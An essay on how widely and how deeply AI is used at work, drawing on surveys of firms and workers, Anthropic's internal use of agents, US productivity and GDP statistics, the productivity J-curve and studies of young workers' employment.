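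They can also use a great deal of computing power. At $7,000 a day, one of OpenAI's heaviest users would use $1.75 million worth of AI in a year of 250 working days. That may be a bargain for a company trying to build the best model in the world, but an accounting firm would not spend it on a bookkeeper who earns $60,000, even if the bookkeeper became several times more productive.

The AI companies show that an organisation can quickly hand over a large share of its work to AI when the conditions are right. Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading a quarter of it within about six months, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economy to take decades to change. A software company with good automated tests could probably copy some of this. A hospital would find it much harder, since it can't try a thousand versions of a treatment to see which works.

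It is less clear that Anthropic could have done this without better models. By Kwa's account, code per person had reached 2.5 times its old level by the end of 2025, then rose to 5.8 times in the next quarter, when staff had access to a much stronger model, Mythos Preview. People were presumably also getting better at using AI, but such a large jump in one quarter suggests that the new model caused much of the increase.

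## How deeply AI is used at work, and what holds use back

Few workplaces use AI as heavily as Anthropic does. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these firms, 69 per cent used some form of AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. About 3,000 American employees averaged 1.8 hours, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026).

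If AI makes people twice as fast during those 1.8 hours, they save 1.8 hours, or 4.5 per cent of a 40-hour week. But 89 per cent of executives reported that AI had no effect on productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90 per cent reported none on employment. Productivity here meant sales per employee, so time that staff save counts only if the firm then sells more or employs fewer people.

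The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or a little under half a percentage point a year. American executives expected 2.25 per cent, while American employees expected 0.9. The executives know their firms well, but they use AI for 1.5 hours a week and may not know what the models can do. They may also have assumed that the models would improve, so we can't tell from their forecasts what they would expect if progress stalled.

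Hours of use are also a poor measure of agents' work, because agents can work while nobody is watching. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Someone who spends two minutes starting an agent that then works for three hours would report almost no hours of use in a survey.

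### Many users, few tasks

The most detailed evidence on workers comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, which covers a representative sample of American adults under 65. Between August 2025 and May 2026, Bick, Blandin and colleagues asked nearly 14,000 workers for their occupation (*What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, 2026). They showed each worker the ten most important tasks in that occupation, according to O\*NET, a US government database. The workers picked out the tasks they performed, then which of those AI regularly helped them with.

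By May 2026, 45 per cent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, up from 33 per cent in August 2024. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes this use as widespread but shallow. More than 80 per cent of occupations had at least one in five workers using AI, but only 40 per cent had more than half. Fewer than 3 per cent of tasks had a majority of workers using AI for them. In the occupations where AI use is most common, nearly all workers use it, but different workers use it for different parts of the job.

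American firms show a similar pattern. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed about 117,000 replies to a Census Bureau survey with a response rate of roughly 10 per cent. About 18 per cent of firms used AI, most of them in no more than three business functions, typically sales and marketing, strategy or IT. Two-thirds of the firms that used AI did so only to help people with their tasks, not to take over tasks or create new ones.

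The share of British businesses using AI doubled in about a year. It was 16 per cent in early 2025, according to Technopolis, which helped to run the first government survey. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) surveyed 3,503 businesses by telephone between January and April. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the share had reached 32 per cent by then.

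A firm counts as an AI user whether one employee uses AI or the firm has rebuilt its whole accounts department around it. YouGov's *One in three workers in Britain say they are using AI* reports that, among British workers who use AI for their job, 60 per cent use it to do "very little" of that job and only 6 per cent use it for all or most of their work.

### How surveys can find 18 per cent or 78

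Estimates of how many firms and workers use AI differ enormously, even for the same country and month. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compared three American surveys from the end of 2025:

| Survey | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Share of firms that use AI | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Share of workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
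| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Share of workers whose firm uses language models | 54% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Share of workers whose firm uses any AI | 78% |

Much of the difference comes from what each survey counts. Suppose a country has 95 firms with 10 employees each and 5 firms with 500 each, and 15 of the small firms and 4 of the large ones use AI. Then 19 per cent of firms use it, but 62 per cent of employees work for a firm that does. If half of those employees use it themselves, 31 per cent of all workers do. American employment is also concentrated in large firms. Those with at least 250 employees make up less than 1 per cent of firms but employ more than half of the workforce.

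Allen thinks differences of this kind probably explain most of the variation. But they can't explain all of it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that weighting the Census results by employment raised the rate only from 18 to 32 per cent, still far below the 78 per cent that executives reported in the Survey of Business Uncertainty.

Measured adoption also depends on how the survey question is worded. Until late 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", and a baker who used ChatGPT for advertising could reasonably have answered no. The Bureau then began asking about "any of its business functions", and the measured rate rose almost immediately from about 10 to 17 per cent, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). European statisticians instead show firms a list of eight AI technologies, which probably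 reminds people of uses they would otherwise forget.

Data on selected groups give higher rates still. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) notes that nearly nine in ten respondents to a survey by the consultancy McKinsey said their organisation regularly used AI, but more than a third of them worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. Ramp, a payments company, found that 55.9 per cent of its American business customers paid for an AI product in September 2026. That figure doesn't depend on anyone's memory, but it misses free tools and covers only businesses that use Ramp.

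How often people use AI matters more for the capability overhang than any of these rates. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41 per cent of workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, but only 12 per cent had used it every day in the previous week. In the survey of executives, 35 per cent used AI for up to an hour a week.

### What AI could do and what people use it for

Anthropic compared what people did with Claude at work with earlier estimates of what language models could do, to show how far use fell short of theory. According to those estimates, models could in theory help with 94 per cent of the tasks in computing and mathematical occupations and 90 per cent of those in office and administrative work. But these are estimates of exposure, and nobody had tested whether a model could do each task well enough for an employer.

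In *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026) tried to measure both how much AI is used at work and what it can do. To measure use, they matched about 790,000 publicly available, work-related ChatGPT conversations to tasks in the O\*NET database. Only 0.4 per cent of occupations showed AI use in at least three-quarters of their tasks. An earlier study by Anthropic, using its own customers' conversations, found 4 per cent.

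In a test of ability, an agent running on the model Kimi-k2.5 attempted almost 5,000 simulated tasks from nine occupations. In these occupations, it could complete the right sequence of steps more often than people were using AI for such tasks, judging by the conversations. But it got the details wrong much more often than the sequence, and made only about 60 per cent of the required tool calls correctly. If an agent opens the right customer's invoice but enters the wrong amount, the firm can't use the result, even though the agent followed the correct procedure.

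The comparison probably overstates unused capability for two other reasons. Many of the conversations involved models as old as GPT-3.5, and Kimi-k2.5 is much newer, so part of the gap comes from progress between the two. Kimi-k2.5 also wrote the scenarios and simulated the software and the user, which may have made the tasks tidier than real office work. But it is not among the strongest models of late 2026, and a better one might make fewer mistakes.

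Researchers also struggle to tell from conversations what work people do. Bick and colleagues found that the task rankings from Claude, ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and their own survey agreed only weakly. When someone asks a chatbot to improve a paragraph, a researcher usually can't tell whether it belongs to a legal brief or a sales report. In OpenAI's data, more than 15 per cent of conversations therefore count as editing documents, although only 2.4 per cent of workers are in occupations that list this as a separate task.

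Their survey allows a more direct comparison, because workers reported their own occupations. The best exposure scores predicted about half of the variation in use between occupations, and the worst only 5 per cent. One prediction was that 61 per cent of medical secretaries would be using AI, but only 16.8 per cent were. Special education teachers and office machine repairers used it about twice as much as predicted. Both jobs involve a lot of physical or face-to-face work, but also planning and looking things up, and the people who do them can often decide how to work.

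### Practice and the design of work

Several explanations for shallow use could be true at once, but they predict different patterns. If lack of practice holds people back, workers with the same tasks should differ widely in how much they use AI, and those who have used it longer should use it for more of their work. Bick and colleagues found both patterns. People with at least six months' experience used AI for more of their tasks, while age, education and sex explained little of the difference between workers.

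This is the best support in the surveys for Mollick's view that people mostly don't know how to use what they have. It also fits OpenAI's finding that power users use seven times as much reasoning as typical users. But some people may have more experience partly because they found AI useful from the start. A teacher who got a good first lesson plan from ChatGPT had a reason to keep using it, while one who got a useless plan may have stopped. After six months the first teacher has more experience and uses AI more, even if practice taught her nothing.

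Most people also seem to be learning to use AI on their own. In YouGov's survey, only a quarter of the workers who used AI said they did so because their employer required it.

If firms get little from AI because they haven't redesigned their work, those that have should see larger effects than those that only hand out chatbots. Some evidence suggests they do. In *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs*, Etheridge and Morais analysed an early 2026 survey of nearly 700 small and medium-sized British firms. About one in five of the firms with AI systems built for their own operations said AI had led them to cut staff, against 3 per cent of those that used only generic tools such as ChatGPT. But only about one firm in ten had such a system, so roughly 14 firms with one reported cuts.

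Bonney and colleagues found a similar pattern in the much larger Census study. Employment tended to fall at firms that built AI into their business functions and invested in their operations to support it. Once the researchers accounted for those changes, employees' use of AI for individual tasks made no difference to employment. Firms that used AI more broadly also performed better, though this may be because successful firms have more money and time for such projects.

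Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often meant reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. They described few layoffs but less hiring. These companies are Anthropic's customers, so the interviews can't show how often a firm reorganised and gained nothing.

This evidence fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account, in which organisations change more slowly than individuals. Job cuts are an imperfect sign of success, though. A firm can cut staff expecting AI to do their work and then find that AI can't, and a firm that uses AI to serve more customers may not cut anyone.

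### Data, liability and security

If poor access to data limits AI use, firms with modern, well-connected systems should use AI more, whatever their other strengths. A model can't match invoices, for example, if it can't open them. In *Who Adopts AI?*, Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues found this pattern in Danish firms, where use depended strongly on size, digital infrastructure and the education of the workforce, and much less on a firm's performance. The Bennett School (2026) similarly found that British firms that used AI differed from those that didn't in size rather than productivity. Yotzov and colleagues, however, found more use among productive firms, so the evidence on performance is mixed.

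Size may matter because connecting the data costs about as much in a small firm as in a large one. If the work costs $50,000, a firm with 1,000 office workers pays $50 per worker, while a firm with ten pays $5,000 per worker. But large firms also do more kinds of work, so it is more likely that at least one employee uses AI for something.

Firms name data as an obstacle to using AI. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) reports on a May 2026 survey of businesses in the bank's part of the American Midwest and South. A third of them made little or no use of AI, and 38 per cent of that group blamed a lack of skills, data or technical infrastructure. The survey combined these three into a single answer, so it doesn't show how many firms better data alone would have helped. British decision-makers also mentioned poor data quality in a survey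 described in DigiWorld's *AI initiatives in UK businesses*, but it was done for Snowflake, which sells software for managing data.

Liability and regulation should matter most where records are private or mistakes have serious consequences. Medical secretaries fit this pattern, as do tasks such as prescribing treatment and checking documents for compliance, where people use AI less than its theoretical usefulness would suggest. Yet 63 per cent of workers in finance use generative AI, one of the highest rates of any industry, even though banks are heavily regulated. People also use AI more than predicted to research laws and legal precedents. Regulation therefore seems to keep AI out of particular tasks rather than whole industries. For example, a bank employee can use AI to summarise a public report without letting it decide who gets a loan.

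Medical secretaries may use AI so little for other reasons. Bick and colleagues found that clerical workers in general used it less than predicted, and suggested that many have modest technical skills. They also have less freedom than teachers to change how they work.

The surveys contain much less about security. One banker told the St. Louis Fed that false statements by models and weak controls over the systems were limiting wider use. If security fears were a major obstacle, firms with sensitive data should use AI much more once they had a version that kept the data in-house. None of these surveys compared firms before and after such a change, so it remains unclear how much these fears limit use.

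### What deeper use costs

The price of the best models can't explain why people use cheap ones so little. A $20 monthly subscription pays for itself if it saves half an hour a month for an employee who costs $40 an hour. Many employees already have access through work or could use a free version. Even chief executives and finance directors, who could easily afford any subscription, average 1.5 hours of AI use a week.

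Price matters more for agents, which can use far more computation than a chatbot. In *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40 per cent of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 per cent. The difference could arise because agents are expensive, or because they need engineers whom small firms don't have.

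SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI* reports that cost, skills and trust held back the 1,320 small British businesses in one survey. Only 6 per cent of them had built AI into daily work across the business. Much of the cost to these firms may come from the time it takes to choose a tool, set it up and train people. The price of a given level of model performance has been falling rapidly, but that doesn't reduce the time staff spend in training.

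### Where the models fall short

Some people don't use AI because it can't do their work. In the St. Louis Fed's survey, 34 per cent of businesses that used AI little or not at all said the tools were not yet useful for their needs, almost as many as blamed problems with skills, data or infrastructure. Some of them may have tried only a weak model, and only once. But nobody in Bick and colleagues' survey reported using AI to drive trucks or collect samples from patients, and training people to use chatbots would not change that.

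If model ability were also the main limit in office work, use should rise sharply when much better models appear. So far the number of users has grown fairly steadily. The share of American workers using generative AI rose by 12 points in the 21 months to May 2026. The Census Bureau's figure for firms stayed between 17 and 20 per cent from December 2025 to May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. But these figures count users, and a better model may mostly affect how much work existing users give it. At Anthropic, the amount of code per person jumped in the quarter when staff got a much stronger model.

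The models' limited ability also holds back use at Anthropic, where employees have plenty of practice, money and access. Wilmers and colleagues found that even its non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. These employees now spend time building tools to keep track of the agents instead. Training employees can't completely remove this obstacle, because the output needs reading as long as the agents make mistakes.

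### Two people with the same job

The strongest evidence of untapped use is that some workers use AI for a task while others who perform the same task don't. Both groups could use much the same models, so a general lack of model ability can't explain the difference. If every worker used AI for as many tasks as the heaviest users in the same occupation do, use would be far deeper even if the models didn't improve.

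But the non-users may have good reasons. Two accountants can both "prepare financial reports" even if one gets neat spreadsheets from clients and the other gets shoeboxes of receipts. One may have a manager who accepts a quick draft, while the other has to be able to defend every figure. O\*NET's descriptions are too broad to show such differences, and Bick and colleagues did not measure how much time the non-users would have saved.

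Learning to use AI also takes time. If an employee needs 20 hours to learn to use it for a task and saves ten minutes a week, she needs 120 weeks to get the time back. While models keep improving, she might sensibly wait for one that needs less instruction, though she would have less reason to wait if progress stopped.

An experiment could test whether employees who rarely use AI are missing an opportunity or making a sensible choice. A large firm could train a random half of these employees to use AI, give everyone the same model, and compare the two groups' work a year later. If the trained group produced more, even after counting the hours spent in training, many of the untrained employees had been missing an opportunity. If the trained employees went back to their old habits and produced no less, their original decision to use AI rarely was probably sensible.

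## What productivity and employment statistics show

Nobody has run that experiment on a whole economy, but if AI made enough people much more productive, national statistics would eventually show it. The latest American figures look good at first sight. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December, output per hour in businesses outside farming grew at an annualised rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020.

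An annualised rate is the growth that would result if a quarter's pace continued for a year. Output per hour rose by about 1.2 per cent in those three months, which compounds to 4.9 per cent over four quarters. Annualising magnifies short-term fluctuations. Compared with the same quarter a year earlier, productivity grew by 2.4 per cent, which is the year-on-year rate.

The bureau's original estimates were 3.6 per cent annualised and, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026), 2.1 per cent year on year. It revised them mainly because new data showed more output; its estimate of hours worked barely changed. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, reports that estimated annualised GDP growth for the quarter had risen from 3.4 to 4.3 per cent. A single quarter is therefore poor evidence, and longer averages are more useful.

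Productivity has grown by an average of 2.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019. That is well above the 1.5 per cent a year of the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019, but close to the average of 2.2 per cent since 1947. If growth had stayed at 1.5 per cent, output per hour would now be about 5 per cent lower. The gain is valuable, but nearly half of the period came before ChatGPT existed.

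### Building AI and using it

Building a data centre adds the same amount to GDP whether or not the models it runs ever help anyone, because GDP measures what a country produces, including data centres. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on one, of which $4 billion goes to American builders and suppliers and $6 billion to foreign chipmakers. Investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $6 billion, so GDP rises by $4 billion.

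The first estimate for the third quarter showed business investment rising at an annualised 12.7 per cent and investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4 per cent (Rainey, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, 2026). According to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), much of the AI spending went on imports, so its net contribution to growth was more modest. The biggest change from the previous quarter came from inventories, which are goods that firms had produced but not yet sold.

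AI investment can also displace other projects. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, notes that investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025 and that some businesses can't find construction workers. If builders put up a data centre instead of a warehouse, GDP rises by much less than the data centre costs.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, estimated that AI-related investment had added about 1.3 percentage points to recent American growth (EconoTimes, *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*, 2026). Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen subtracted imported equipment in their own estimate and found that the contribution varied a lot from quarter to quarter, because imports sometimes cancelled out much of the investment (*The AI Buildout and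 the Economy*, 2026).

A business's purchase of an AI tool doesn't by itself raise GDP. If a law firm pays $100,000 a year for an AI tool, the AI company's output goes up by $100,000. But the tool is a cost of producing legal advice, so the law firm's contribution to GDP falls by the same amount unless it sells more advice or saves on something else. Using AI adds to GDP when the firm produces more, or when people it no longer needs produce something elsewhere. A boom in data centres is good evidence that investors expect these gains, but it doesn't show that the gains have happened.

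### Other reasons for the rise

International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) reports the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's finding that output per hour grew by 2.5 per cent a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, compared with 1.5 per cent from 2005 to 2022. The bank tries to separate the effects of more investment and more intensive use of workers and equipment from other sources of growth. It attributes 1.3 percentage points of the 2.5 to these effects, nearly twice as much as in the earlier period.

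These two causes explain about 0.6 points of the one-point acceleration. That leaves roughly 0.4 points a year for everything else, including AI, other new technology, a better-trained workforce and errors in the data. Even if AI accounted for all of it, the effect would be moderate, though still several times what Acemoglu predicts.

Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, used the same bank's data to argue that little had happened to productivity by the end of 2025. Productivity grew at an annualised 1.8 per cent in the fourth quarter, but by only 0.2 per cent over the year after the bank removed the effect of using workers and machines more intensively. The contrast is less striking than it looks because one figure covers a quarter and the other a year, but 0.2 per cent is very low.

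Recoveries from recessions have a similar effect. Fatás and Mihov (2026) found in *The Mechanics of Recoveries* that American labour productivity has typically grown by 4.3 per cent a year during postwar recoveries and by 1.7 per cent a year after them. Most of the difference came from firms working their staff and equipment harder, not from better technology. The average since 2019 includes the recovery from the pandemic recession and covers less than seven years, so that recovery raises it more than it would raise the average of a twelve-year cycle.

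### Attempts to isolate AI's part

The national accounts have no separate line for AI, so researchers look for its effects indirectly, often by comparing industries. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, did this for the agency that calculates American GDP. In their main model, AI appeared to raise productivity and save on inputs. This is weak evidence, however, because the results became less robust when Highfill and Samuels changed their assumption about when AI became widespread.

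Soto and colleagues sorted industries by how exposed they are to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group (information, finance, and professional and business services). But the differences between the groups have stayed fairly constant over time, so a technology so recent can't be their main cause.

The information sector may be an exception. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that the sector's output per worker rose by 13.7 per cent in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.2 per cent for the whole economy. The sector's productivity has long grown faster than the economy's, averaging 7.7 per cent a year since 2010, so about 6 percentage points of the latest rise are unusual.

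The sector employs only 1.8 per cent of workers, but each produces about four times the national average, so it accounts for roughly 7 per cent of the economy. Six extra points of growth there would add about 0.4 points to national productivity growth. This is large enough to matter, but the sector includes data centres and software publishing, so some of the increase may come from selling AI to the rest of the economy. Growth from those sales is weak evidence that the buyers benefit.

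Large gains in a few kinds of work can also be too small to show up in national statistics. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*, reports that Goldman Sachs found no meaningful link across the economy, but gains of about 30 per cent in two uses. If those uses made up 2 per cent of all work, Hulten's formula would give a national gain of 0.6 per cent. Spread over three years, that would add about 0.2 percentage points a year, which is less than the latest revision to year-on-year growth.

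Economists looking at the same aggregate statistics disagree about AI's effect. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity*, Imas (2026) wrote in March that revised data were showing signs of gains from AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) judged the effect to be small so far and thought the recent pickup in productivity probably reflected causes older than generative AI. They still expect AI to have large and lasting effects eventually.

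Jason Furman, who was President Obama's chief economic adviser, told the Chinese business outlet Yicai in July that AI might have added about half a percentage point in total to productivity since 2019, a period in which productivity rose by about 14 per cent. Ilian Mihov, interviewed for the same article before the strong third quarter, saw no gain in total factor productivity (TFP) and said it had fallen in 2026.

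Furman is optimistic because of the capability overhang. He said people use only a small part of what existing models can do, so AI would raise productivity even if the models never improved. His preferred forecast is for productivity growth to rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 per cent a year, far below the 10 per cent that some people in Silicon Valley imagine.

### The productivity J-curve

Furman also thinks that some firms are getting less productive because their staff spend time working out how to use AI. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described this pattern in 2021 as the productivity J-curve. Firms that adopt a new technology have to retrain people and redesign their work, as factories did when they switched to electricity. Statisticians count the hours this takes, but they mostly don't count the redesigned firm as output.

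Suppose a firm's staff work 1,000 hours a month and make one unit of output per hour. For two years, they spend 100 of those hours each month redesigning the firm around AI. They then return to production full-time and make 1,150 units a month for five years, until the redesign goes out of date.

| | Before | Years 1–2 | Years 3–7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on production | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 |
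| Hours spent on redesign | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Units produced per month | 1,000 | 900 | 1,150 |
| Measured output per hour | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| Output per hour if the redesign counts as an investment | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.11 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 per cent at first, although the staff are working as well as ever. Later it rises to 15 per cent above its starting point, which overstates the gain. The redesign took 2,400 hours, which would otherwise have produced 2,400 units. Spread over the five years of benefits, that loss comes to 40 units a month, so the true gain is 11 per cent. A graph of measured productivity is therefore roughly J-shaped.

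Firms go through this at different times. Furman guesses that perhaps a tenth of firms have already worked out how to use AI and gained a lot, while most have hardly started. If 10 per cent of the economy were at 1.15 and another 15 per cent were at 0.90, the gains and losses would cancel out, and the national figures would show no effect from AI.

Supporters of the J-curve can explain away any disappointing figure by saying that the dip isn't over, but the theory has limits that researchers could check. The missing output can't be much larger than the effort that went into the redesign. If people across the economy spent 1 per cent of their working hours on it, measured output would be about 1 per cent too low, and measured growth would be too low only while that share was rising. Researchers could survey firms about how many hours they spend on this work. If the answer were close to zero,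 there would be no hidden investment to explain weak results.

If AI's gains are delayed until firms redesign their work, firms that redesigned early should overtake similar firms that didn't, within a period that the theory's supporters name in advance. A delayed gain would be hard to believe in if firms that started in 2023 had no lead by 2030. The industries most exposed to AI should also pull further ahead of the rest, which Soto and colleagues propose to watch for. If spending on redesign levelled off and neither of these things happened, the better explanation would be that AI adds little.

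New models make the J-curve theory harder to test, because a firm may have to redesign its work again before the first redesign has raised productivity. If models stopped improving, firms could finish adapting, and a few years later we would know whether the gains had arrived. For now, the national figures neither confirm nor rule out the J-curve. Productivity is growing faster than in the 2010s, so any dip caused by firms adapting is too small to detect amid the other causes of growth.

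### Employment of young workers

Employment data might reveal AI's effects sooner, because payroll records are available within weeks and show individual workers. The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. It found no sign that AI is destroying jobs across the economy. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent, and by 4 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

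Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 11 per cent in the occupations more exposed to AI and rose by 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. Their employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no such gap. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them.

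We would expect this pattern if AI could do a beginner's work but not an expert's. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues are careful not to claim that AI caused it. Employment in the exposed and less exposed occupations had already moved differently before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

Education makes it even harder to isolate AI's effect on young people's employment. In one version of the analysis, their employment grew 18 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The difference fell to 9 points when the researchers allowed for how many graduates each occupation employs. When they also allowed for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates. But AI may also be hurting them because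 it is good at the work they do, in which case adjusting for education hides part of its effect.

### Comparing firms and workers that use AI

The ADP study shows which occupations are exposed to AI, but not which employers use it. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) provides that information for a sample of Danish workplaces. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accounting, journalism and software development. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024, then compared how pay and hours had changed for people who used chatbots and for similar people who didn't.

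They found no difference, and their estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2 per cent. This was also true of people who used chatbots every day and of firms that provided training. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but it had not fallen more at firms that encouraged chatbot use than at other firms.

Humlum and Vestergaard interpret this as the bottom of a J-curve. Employers were investing in training and checking AI's output, and 85 per cent of users spent the time they saved on other tasks. But we would see the same result if chatbots weren't very useful. The study also can't show whether workers produced more, because it measures pay and hours, and an employer may keep the gain. Its records end before firms began to use agents widely, so the result mostly concerns models much weaker than today's.

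An American study of firms, *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026), found rising employment instead. It combined records of AI spending by customers of the payments company Ramp with job histories from online profiles, and compared firms that had started paying for AI with firms that started later. Over two years, the third of adopters that spent most per employee grew their workforce by 10.2 per cent more than the later starters, and their entry-level staff by 12 per cent more. The other adopters showed no significant change. The study became widely known through a Financial Times report on nearly 22,000 companies, which *The AI Economy Is Booming, but Who's Actually Creating Value* (Solis, 2026) discusses.

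It is doubtful that AI caused this growth. The heavy spenders had only 27 employees on average and were already growing quickly. At the group's typical spending of $34 per employee a month, a firm of that size would spend about $900 a month on AI, far less than the cost of three new employees. A start-up that has just raised money may buy AI tools and hire people at the same time. Comparing such firms with later adopters reduces this problem, but the two groups' employment already differed significantly in 3 of the 11 months tested before adoption. Nearly all of the growth was in the information sector.

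### Why the studies conflict

These results are less contradictory than they seem, because the studies compare different things. For example, if young people's employment rises from 100 to 112 at firms that use AI heavily and falls from 900 to 750 at all other firms, it falls by almost 14 per cent overall, despite the growth at the heavy users. The other firms might have lost customers to the heavy users, or cut hiring for reasons unrelated to AI.

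The samples differ too. ADP's records contain few firms with fewer than ten employees, while Ramp's heavy spenders are mostly small technology companies. The Ramp study defines "entry-level" by rank rather than age. Highfill and Samuels, who studied whole industries, found that AI was associated with a shift towards younger and less educated workers, the opposite of what the ADP data suggest.

More recent findings are mixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention government records that show a similar pattern among young American workers, and a study with tentative evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California. Solis reports that Yale's Budget Lab still finds no clear effect of AI on overall American employment. The Census study found that employment tended to fall at firms that built AI into their operations, whereas Ramp's heavy spenders grew.

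Better data on which firms use AI would help but wouldn't be enough. A firm that stops hiring graduates this year because it expects AI to do their work next year would still count as a non-user. If many firms do this, comparing users with non-users will miss some of the jobs lost because of AI. Those losses would also be evidence of what employers expect from future models, not of what today's models can do.
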